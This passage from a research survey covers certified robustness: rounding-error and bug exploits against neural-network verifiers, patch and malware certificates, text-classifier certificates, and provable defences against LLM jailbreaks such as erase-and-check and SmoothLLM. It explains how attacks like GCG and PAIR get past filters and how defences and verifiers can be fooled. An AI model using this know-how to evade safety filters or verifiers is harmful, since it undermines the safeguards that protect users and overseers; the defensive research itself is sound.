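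Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the norm limit, but they disagree with Mangal and colleagues about whether a system can rely on it. The system never receives the original picture, so it cannot measure how much an attacker has changed it. A certificate that comes with a prediction is therefore most useful where something else limits the attacker, such as a sensor that allows only slight interference.

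Certificates can also help attackers find adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), by Cullen and colleagues, concludes that a certificate narrows the attacker's search by identifying where adversarial examples cannot be. For example, once an attacker has altered a picture enough to fool the classifier, the altered picture's certificate shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. This makes the change smaller and less noticeable.

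Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This protects against outsiders, but an attacker who knows the whole model can compute the certificates, and Carlini and colleagues had advised researchers to assume such an attacker. Knowing a certificate does not help an attacker break its guarantee, since changes within the certified radius still fail to alter the prediction.

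Mangal and colleagues note that if a system refuses uncertified pictures, an attacker can also make it less useful by submitting pictures that fail the check, even if the system never gives a wrong label.

### When the certificate is false

All these arguments assume that the certificates are valid. But computers round their arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to search efficiently for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claims because of such rounding errors.

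Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates for unmodified models. Their program moves a picture towards the nearest rival class, to the edge of its certified ball, and then tries many tiny variations until one changes the label. It succeeded in up to 23% of cases against a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits and up to 15% against a neural network. These figures come from measuring the size of each change in ordinary rounded arithmetic. The attack still worked, though less often, when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the size instead.

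Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even after reducing the radius by 0.1. They proposed computing each radius with intervals instead, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.

Floating-point rounding can also invalidate the certificates of randomized smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a case in which the certified radius is 1.26 but an adversarial example lies 0.8 away. It also presents a sound version that runs almost as fast as the standard method on images with integer pixel values. For the image classifiers tested, the two methods gave very similar certificates. This suggests that rounding seldom invalidates certificates by accident and matters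 mainly when someone exploits it.

Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo. They trained a non-robust network on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the code calculate far too small a Lipschitz constant. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%, compared with 62.8% for GloRo's robust network. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, and the code had certified each of those 8,682 digits as robust.

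Because of a second bug, the certifier would certify, at any radius, any picture for which every class had the same score. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The new certifier uses exact fractions and never underestimates the Lipschitz constant, though some rounding problems remain outside it.

One of those problems is that the network a verifier analyses may differ from the network a computer runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic, much as the sum above does. As mathematically defined, the network behaves well, but on hardware the attacker chooses, the component changes the network's labels. The attack misled every verifier they tested.

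Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. The verifier would have to account for the hardware and software that run the network, including parallel processors that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Szász and colleagues argue that this would take much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible alternative.

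The attacks on GloRo's constants and on deployed networks require control over a network's weights or design, so they are a serious concern for anyone who downloads a supposedly certified model and less of a concern for a company that trains and runs its own.

### Patches and malware

Some researchers responded to the criticism of norm balls by certifying against attacks that people actually carry out. A patch attack lets the attacker change the pixels in one small area as much as they like, like a sticker on a sign. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2021, defends against it by covering parts of the picture with blank masks. The masks overlap so that at least one covers the patch, wherever it is. The system then follows two steps:

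1. Label the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If its label survives all of them, output that label. If no such label survives, output the majority label.

If the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, a wrong label caused by the patch cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch. Passing this check therefore certifies the picture against every patch up to the chosen size.

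On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image (about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image). That certified accuracy is high for a fairly realistic threat, and PatchCleanser works with existing classifiers. But the defender has to guess the maximum patch size in advance, and the guarantee does not cover other physical changes, such as a sign being knocked over.

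Malware detectors face attackers every day, and pixel norms make no sense for programs. Cullen and colleagues point to edit distance as a better measure. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. In 2023, Huang and colleagues adapted smoothing to edit distance by deleting random bytes from many copies of a file and taking a vote on the results. With an existing malware detector, they reported a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes.

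Malware authors can change far more than 128 bytes. Gilmer and colleagues had observed that some viruses already encrypt their contents and randomise the code that decrypts them, which changes most of the file while keeping its function. A certificate limited to 128-byte changes rules out small adjustments but not this established method.

### Use outside research

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues knew of no work that had used the standard norm limits to secure a real system. Seven years later, Cullen and colleagues wrote that research on certification had remained at "low levels of technology readiness". They blamed this partly on a lack of useful information for buyers, since papers rarely compare the time, memory and hardware that different methods need.

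Cullen and colleagues also noted that ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST treat security as continuous monitoring of many risks. A certificate could supply one piece of evidence in that process. They suggested that some smaller organisations might satisfy auditors just by recording certificates, but worried that an impressive-sounding guarantee could lead users to neglect other protections.

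Aviation has come closer to a regulated use of certificates. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a study of how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a component, similar to the networks Collins contributed to VNN-COMP. The study explored what evidence a regulator might accept, but did not make certificates a condition of approval.

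## Certificates for text classifiers, 2019 to 2025

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word. Researchers certifying text classifiers therefore replaced the norm ball with a list of permitted substitutions or a limit on the number of edits. Text was also a more realistic setting than photographs, because spammers and propagandists already rewrite messages to get past filters.

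### Too many sentences to check

If an attacker can keep each word of a 20-word sentence or swap it for any of five substitutes, there are 6²⁰ possible sentences, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 116 years to check them all.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studied IMDB film reviews, which a classifier has to label positive or negative. It allowed up to eight similar words as replacements for each original word, as long as the result still read naturally. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions.

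The obvious shortcut of making the classifier treat similar words as identical can erase the difference between opposites, because a chain of words, each similar to the next, can connect two words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged all linked words, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

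### Intervals for words

Language networks turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so interval bound propagation can start from a box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. If "good" is (0.5, 0.2) and "fine" is (0.3, 0.4), the box runs from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first dimension and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The box also contains points that match no word, such as (0.5, 0.4), which makes the bound looser. Jia and colleagues reduced this looseness by training an extra layer that rearranged the vectors before they drew the boxes. Without that layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%.

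Their best IMDB network, a small convolutional one, was provably correct on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews under every permitted combination of substitutions. It stayed correct on 75.0% under a search-based attack, so the bounds were nearly exact. Its clean accuracy was 81%. An ordinary network had 89% clean accuracy, but the attack reduced this to 7.9%. Always answering "positive" would give 50% clean and certified accuracy. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best network had 79% clean and 72.7% certified accuracy.

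A group at DeepMind limited the number of changes instead. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed up to three synonyms or three typing errors per sentence. A plain box would be far too large for this, because it would let every word change at once. They started from the sentences with a single change and multiplied each change by three. If u, v and w are the effects of three changes on the sentence's vector x, then

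x + u + v + w = average of (x + 3u), (x + 3v) and (x + 3w).

The region enclosed by these stretched points and the original sentence therefore contains every sentence with up to three changes. The first layer processes each corner of the region separately, and the later layers use ordinary intervals.

With so few changes, the group could also check many sentences exhaustively and make a rare direct comparison between surviving the HotFlip attack and being robust. HotFlip uses gradients to choose the most harmful swaps. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news items sorted by topic.

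| Task and permitted changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Interval | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Interval | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
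| AG News, 2 typing errors | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Interval | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On typing errors in SST, the adversarially trained network scored 74.9% against the HotFlip attack, slightly better than the interval-trained network, but an exhaustive check lowered its score to 25.8%. HotFlip had missed failures as simple as typing "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times". For synonyms, adversarial training was almost as good as interval training. An SST sentence has at most 5,136 permitted versions under synonym substitution, compared with up to 1.4 million under typing errors.

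All these networks were shallow, and Huang and colleagues at DeepMind expected the bounds to loosen as networks got deeper. By 2019, the leading text classifiers were much deeper and used attention.

### Why attention is hard to bound

In a transformer, attention makes each word's new vector a weighted average over the whole text, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, without using the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two words each contribute the value 10, with weights that can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The average is always 10, but interval arithmetic includes cases where both weights are low or both are high, so it puts the average between 8 and 12. The weights are computed from products of two uncertain quantities, which loosens the bounds further, and every later layer amplifies the error.

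Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, replaced the intervals with linear bounds like those of CROWN. For two quantities x and y with lower limits a and b, the product (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, so

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

A similar inequality gives an upper bound. Both bounds are linear in x and y, so the verifier can trace them back to the input words.

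The experiments used transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch to classify reviews. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same when one word's vector moves by up to a given ℓ2 distance. For comparison, a search of the vocabulary found the distance to the nearest word that would change the label. The table gives averages over ten correctly classified sentences from Yelp, a review website.

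| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to the nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The linear bounds are far better than intervals, but with three layers they certify only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, or 29% on the shorter SST sentences. BERT, Google's widely used language network from 2018, has at least 12 layers, and Shi and colleagues left it out as too hard to verify tightly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that plain intervals gave no usable result on BERT. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at "a very early stage".

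### Voting over random synonyms

Smoothing avoids the problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Gaussian noise doesn't suit words, so *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaced every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, and took a vote among the network's predictions on many such copies.

The certificate depends on how far these sets overlap. Suppose 95 of the 100 words in the set for "great" also belong to the set for "superb". Swapping one word for the other can then change any class's vote share by at most five percentage points. For several swaps, the overlaps multiply. Five swaps with an overlap of 0.95 give a combined overlap of 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so a share can change by up to 23 points. The top class could lose 23 points while a rival gains 23, so the prediction is certified only if the top class leads by more than 46 points. With 14 such swaps, the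 required lead exceeds 100 points, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless certified long reviews in which the attacker could change every word. This is possible because a chain of linked synonyms with no more than 100 members gives all of them the same set. Their overlap is then exactly 1, and swapping them has no effect on the vote. But the voting classifier can no longer tell those words apart. Larger sets therefore make certification easier and classification harder, as their results for a small convolutional network on IMDB show:

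| Maximum size of each word's set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

On the same test, the interval methods from 2019 certified 79.7% and 78.7%, so smoothing had only a small advantage on a small network. Its main benefit was that it also worked with BERT, certifying 87.35% of the reviews. An ordinary BERT classifier was 91% accurate on clean text and 20.1% accurate under attack. On a set of Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, still well above the better interval method's 14.0%.

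These figures depend heavily on the synonym list and the test conditions. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* presents 76.45% on IMDB as a clear improvement over earlier methods, although SAFER reported a figure 11 points higher with BERT. The paper also criticises SAFER for linking unrelated words, and reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% while gaining some robustness.

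### Hiding and deleting words

A synonym certificate does not hold if the attacker uses a word that is not on the synonym list. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, needs no list. It makes many copies of the text, replaces a large random share of the words in each, often 90%, with a blank marker, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to ranking documents, explains that this works because most copies contain few or none of the attacker's changes if only a few words were changed. The certificate covers replacing a limited number of words with any others.

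RanMASK still assumes that the number of words stays the same, so inserting one word voids its guarantee. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, closed this gap by deleting the random words altogether. The group, at the University of Melbourne, adapted the method from the malware defence in *RS-Del* (2023). Its certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and for substitutions the argument takes four steps:

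1. Suppose the attacker replaces r words. Delete each word with probability p, choosing the same positions in the original and the altered text.
2. With probability pʳ, all r replaced words disappear. The two shortened texts are then identical, so the network gives them the same label.
3. The vote share of any class can therefore differ between the two texts by at most 1 − pʳ.
4. If the top class leads by d, its label is safe as long as d is greater than 2(1 − pʳ), or equivalently pʳ is greater than 1 − d/2.

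Suppose p is 0.9 and an email gets 95% of the votes for "spam" and 5% for "not spam". Then d is 0.9, so 0.9ʳ must exceed 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the certificate covers five edits. Insertions and deletions don't reduce this number, because a copy that lacks the inserted or removed words could also have come from either text.

At a deletion rate of 90%, a certificate can cover r edits only if 0.9ʳ exceeds 0.5, even when the vote is unanimous, so the limit is six edits. The limit is three edits at a deletion rate of 80% and 13 at 95%. Huang and colleagues at Melbourne estimated the votes from 4,000 copies per text, with 95% confidence. Their base network was RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

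| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

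The spam filter performs almost as well when it is given only about 23 words of each email, because signs of spam occur throughout the message. At least half of the emails are certified against the maximum of six edits. Results are worse for film reviews because the verdict may depend on a single adjective or on the word "not". RanMASK certified the same median number of edits on every task except SatNews, where it certified seven, but its certificates covered only substitutions.

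Practical attacks make more changes than these certificates cover. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with plausible alternatives, reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 94.8% to 9.2%. The same attack reduced CERT-ED's accuracy from 87.9% to 55.3%, so smoothing helped even beyond the certified limit.

### Longer texts

A fixed deletion rate certifies at most the same number of edits for an email of 50 words as for an article of 5,000. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words n:

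deletion rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − k/n.

On average, about k words survive in any text above a certain length. If k is 23, a text of 230 words loses 90% of them and one of 1,000 words loses 97.7%. The ceiling for substitutions rises from six edits in the shorter text to 29 in the longer one, about 3% of the words in each. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they change the text's length and so the deletion rate. The program therefore checks every combination of the three kinds of edit, one radius at a time, until it finds a combination it cannot certify.

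Across four tasks, AdaptDel and a version tuned separately for different lengths raised the average certified number of edits by more than 50%, with clean accuracy at most two points lower than that of earlier smoothing methods. AdaptDel also reports that the median certificate covers up to 10³⁰ times as many texts. That amounts to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more.

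### Paraphrases, new messages and open-ended answers

A paraphrase can keep a sentence's meaning while changing every word. "The film was a waste of an evening" and "I wish I had stayed at home" share no words, so a certificate that covers two edits to either sentence does not cover the other. AdaptDel calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Spammers can even more easily write a new message with the same offer, and no certificate for an old message applies to it.

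Certificates can also cover edits that change the correct label, as they did with handwritten digits. Inserting "not" before "good" can reverse a review's meaning with one edit, yet a certificate for two edits guarantees that the classifier keeps the old label. Allowing only substitutions from a synonym list mostly avoids this problem but covers fewer attacks.

Long documents remain difficult even with a variable deletion rate. A classifier given 23 words from a 10,000-word document can probably identify the topic, but it will usually miss a single harmful paragraph.

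The certificates also need a fixed set of labels. A system that writes an answer may word it differently for every noisy copy, so there may be no majority to certify. Deleting nine-tenths of a request could remove what the user was asking for. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful guarantees for translation, where the output is a whole sentence.

Text classification was still an advance in the size of network that could be certified. BERT and RoBERTa have more than 100 million parameters, and smoothing certified them with little loss of accuracy on some tasks that attract real attackers. Smoothing exploited the redundancy of those tasks. Bounding attention layer by layer had not come close to this result. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing with masks and synonyms to large language models, but uses them as classifiers. The methods therefore carry over most directly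 to a filter that labels a prompt harmful or harmless, and much less easily to the model that answers it.

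## Certificates for language-model safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. From 2023, researchers tried to prove that some jailbreaks could not work. Earlier certificates had relied on a limited set of changes to the input, a fixed list of labels and an exact definition of a mistake. A chatbot has none of these, because an attacker may write any prompt, the answer is free text, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

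Each method therefore proves something narrower. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe three options:

- Certify a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. The proof covers the filter's label and ignores the model behind it.
- Certify a single word. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its answer with "sure", so a proof that it will not do so rules out those attacks, but no others.
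- Certify the answer. A judge program labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the proof covers the judge's label. This is the most general option, but Chen and colleagues expected it to be difficult in practice.

Certifying a filter or an answer means accepting a program's judgement in place of a definition of harm, much as Christiano suggested in 2018. If the filter or the judge is wrong about a request, the proof preserves the error.

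### Erase-and-check

The simplest certificate uses neither noise nor bounds on neurons. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered an attacker who takes a harmful request and adds up to d tokens to it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text. Against tokens added at the end, their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows:

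1. Run a harm filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter objects to any of these versions.

If the attacker added 12 tokens, the version with those 12 tokens erased is the original request. A filter that recognises the original request will therefore catch the attacked one, whatever the 12 tokens were. The certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, so researchers can measure it without running attacks.

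This works because the guarantee only needs to cover harmful prompts. Attackers want those to look harmless, and Kumar and colleagues saw little reason for anyone to make harmless prompts look harmful. An image classifier needs guarantees for every class, since an attacker may want a panda to be classified as a gibbon or the reverse.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens, including the attacker's, it grows as follows:

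| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | about 4.6 million |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, instructed to classify prompts. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and ChatGPT generated the harmless ones.

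| Added tokens | Filter | Harmful requests certified | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | Llama 2 | 92% | 3% |
| Up to 20 at the end | DistilBERT | 100% | about 2% |
| Up to 30 in one block | DistilBERT | 100% | 1.7% |
| Up to 6 scattered | DistilBERT | 100% | 0.8% |

The certificates rule out an attack that succeeds against the unprotected filter. Without the erasing step, the GCG attack, which searches automatically for tokens to append, reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero with only 12 tokens. The main drawback is the time the checks take. Checking one prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, but checking it for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Llama 2 was so much slower that Kumar and colleagues went no further than blocks of 12 tokens and three scattered tokens.

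More checks make false alarms more likely. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless version in a thousand, independently, 611 checks would flag 46% of harmless prompts. The versions of one prompt are similar, so the real effect is much smaller, and Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce it further. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster as the number of versions grew. Erasing words can also reverse a prompt's meaning, as when removing "stop someone" turns a question about how to stop someone breaking into a car into a question about breaking into a car.

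Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most prompts are harmless. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and a filter matches Llama 2's rates, catching 92% of harmful prompts and flagging 3% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it would catch 920 harmful ones and flag almost 30,000 harmless ones.

The 100% figure comes from 120 requests, and a filter that misses 2.5% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. DistilBERT had trained on other requests from the same collection, so the test is weak evidence of how well it detects harmful requests in a different style. The certificate covers only additions to requests that the filter already recognises as harmful, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who rewords a request until the filter misses it even with nothing added.

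Adding text to a request can also change its meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. The whole prompt may then be harmless, but erase-and-check still has to flag it.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, protected the model that writes the answer instead of putting a filter in front of it. They made several copies of a prompt, changed a share of the characters in each at random and ran the model on every copy. A judge program then classified each answer as harmful or not. If more than half were harmful, the system returned one of those, and otherwise it returned one of the others. Because the vote was on the judge's verdicts, the answers did not have to match word for word.

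The method relies on the observation that attack strings appended to a request usually stopped working when a tenth of their characters were changed at random. Robey and colleagues turned this into an assumption that an attack string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. They called such a string k-unstable.

With that assumption, the rest is a matter of counting. Let α be the probability that a random copy has at least k changed characters in the attack string. With N copies, and a tie counting as safe, the defence succeeds with probability

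Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The attacked prompts for Llama 2 had an average of 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack string. For ten copies, the formula gives:

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Chance that one copy is safe (α) | Chance that the defence succeeds |
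|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on k, which is a property of the attack. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images holds for every change within the radius, but SmoothLLM's formula holds only for attacks that are fragile enough. A defender cannot know k for an attack nobody has tried yet.

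SmoothLLM did well as a practical defence in the original tests. The GCG attack had succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna, an open chatbot, and on about half against Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt, each with some characters randomly replaced, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%. An attack that Robey and colleagues designed against SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary GCG.

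SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. A few typing errors do not stop such a request from being persuasive. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

The random changes also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of the characters changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided most of this loss in a variant that returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that it resists attacks similarly well, but the formula does not cover it, because the answer the user receives was not one of those voted on.

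### Replacing the assumption with a measurement

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working at some number of changes. They ran GCG and PAIR against the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and altered more and more characters in the attack strings. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, it followed the curve

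success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013.

They therefore weakened the assumption to allow a copy with at least k changed characters in the attack string to still produce a jailbreak, but with probability at most ε. Each copy is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε) times the chance of k or more changes, and the vote works as before.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organisation that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve drops to 0.05 at 5.49 changes, so k is 6. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and 10% of the prompt is changed, one copy is safe with a probability of about 93%. They recommend ten copies, but by the formula two would raise the probability to 99.5%.

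The measurement doesn't justify that last step. The curve gives an average over many attacks, but the formula requires a limit that holds for each attack separately. Suppose 5% of attack strings survive any number of changes and the other 95% always fail. The average survival rate is still 5%, but voting cannot stop the strings that always survive, so the defence would stop 95% of attacks however many copies it used. The floor in the measured curve could come from a few such strings.

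The result also depends on how the defence alters the text. When Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced a block of neighbouring characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve levelled off at 4.3%. Reaching ε = 0.05 then requires changing 28 characters, but altering 10% of a 240-character prompt changes only 24.

They accept that the numbers do not carry over to other attacks or models. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher rate, and they advise developers to fit a new curve for every combination of model, attack and type of change. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The revised certificate is more realistic than the original, but it gives up the protection against attacks not yet invented that had made proofs attractive.

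### Smoothing a harm filter

A smoothed filter can give a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. Chen and colleagues ran a harm filter on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and averaged its scores, where 1 means harmful and 0 harmless. In one version, each token has a probability β of being hidden behind a blank marker. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability βᵈ. By the same argument as for deleted words in text classifiers, the average score g obeys

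g(attacked prompt) ≥ g(original prompt) − (1 − βᵈ).

The noise here is much weaker. Those classifiers worked with a tenth of the words, whereas Chen and colleagues hid only a tenth of the tokens (β = 0.1) so that the filter could still read the request. At that setting, replacing a single token can lower the guaranteed score by 0.9. A filter that flags prompts with an average score above 0.5 therefore can't certify any prompt against even one replacement, because a perfect score of 1 could fall to 0.1.

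Lowering the threshold to 0.000046 yielded certificates. If the filter gives yes-or-no answers, 46 "harmful" verdicts among a million noisy copies are enough to flag a prompt. At this threshold the method can certify prompts against up to four replaced tokens, since 0.1⁴ is above 0.000046 and 0.1⁵ is below it.

Chen and colleagues built filters from four language models and tested them on 50 AdvBench requests, using a million noisy copies of each request and a 99% confidence level. The table gives the average number of replacements certified.

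| Filter built from | Tokens, replaced at random | Tokens, hidden at random | Characters, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Estimated limit set by meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The theorem behind these numbers is sound and treats the filter as a black box, so it applies to a large commercial model as easily as to a small one. The weak point is the low threshold of 0.000046. Raising it to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero in the configurations tested, for both ways of altering tokens. The paper chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from another benchmark, and cautions that this does not provide an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. A smoothed filter also needs very many copies to tell an average score of 0.00005 from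 one of 0.00004.

Better mathematics would not help much with short requests, as the last row of the table shows. A request's harmful meaning may depend on two tokens, one for the action and one for the target. Replacing both can make the request harmless, which changes its correct label. If K tokens carry the harmful meaning, a filter that judges every prompt correctly cannot guarantee the label "harmful" against K replacements, so the limit is K − 1 replacements. Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for each request, and the average limit was 2.12.

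Their certificates for GPT-4o almost reach that limit, but counting changed words is the wrong way to measure an attack. An attacker gains nothing by replacing the words that make a request harmful, because the model would then answer a different question. Attackers keep those words and add or reword others, often far more than two. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the number of changed tokens does not match differences in meaning.

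In longer prompts, more tokens can carry the meaning. Repeating each request five times raised the estimated limit to 14.6 tokens, but the certificates for the Llama-3-8B filter reached only 6.6 to 6.8 tokens, even with more noise. The noise hides important tokens as often as unimportant ones. Noise that spared the important tokens might help, but nobody had a practical way to prove tight guarantees for it.

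For attacks that append text, they protected the first ten tokens of the request from noise and added padding after it. The Llama-3-8B filter was then certified against an average of 6.4 to 6.6 replaced tokens in the rest of the request and the padding. The GCG suffixes in their tests were 20 tokens long. Erase-and-check covers additions of that length with far fewer runs of the filter, but it does not cover replacements.

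### Keeping random subsets of a prompt

In February 2026, Cheng, Yang and colleagues reported a much larger number in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They claimed certificates for an average of 14.6 token changes on Llama-3-8B, with little loss of ordinary performance, but the 14.6 figure does not withstand scrutiny.

Cheng and colleagues' method leaves the developer's instructions intact and keeps a random subset of the tokens in the user's message. It blocks the model from attending to the other tokens, so the kept tokens stay in their original positions. The model refuses or answers each thinned copy, and the system takes a vote. Because ordinary models perform poorly on prompts with gaps, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B further on thinned prompts with known safety labels.

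Suppose that the message has n tokens, the system keeps k of them, and the attacker replaces r. A copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

ρ = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

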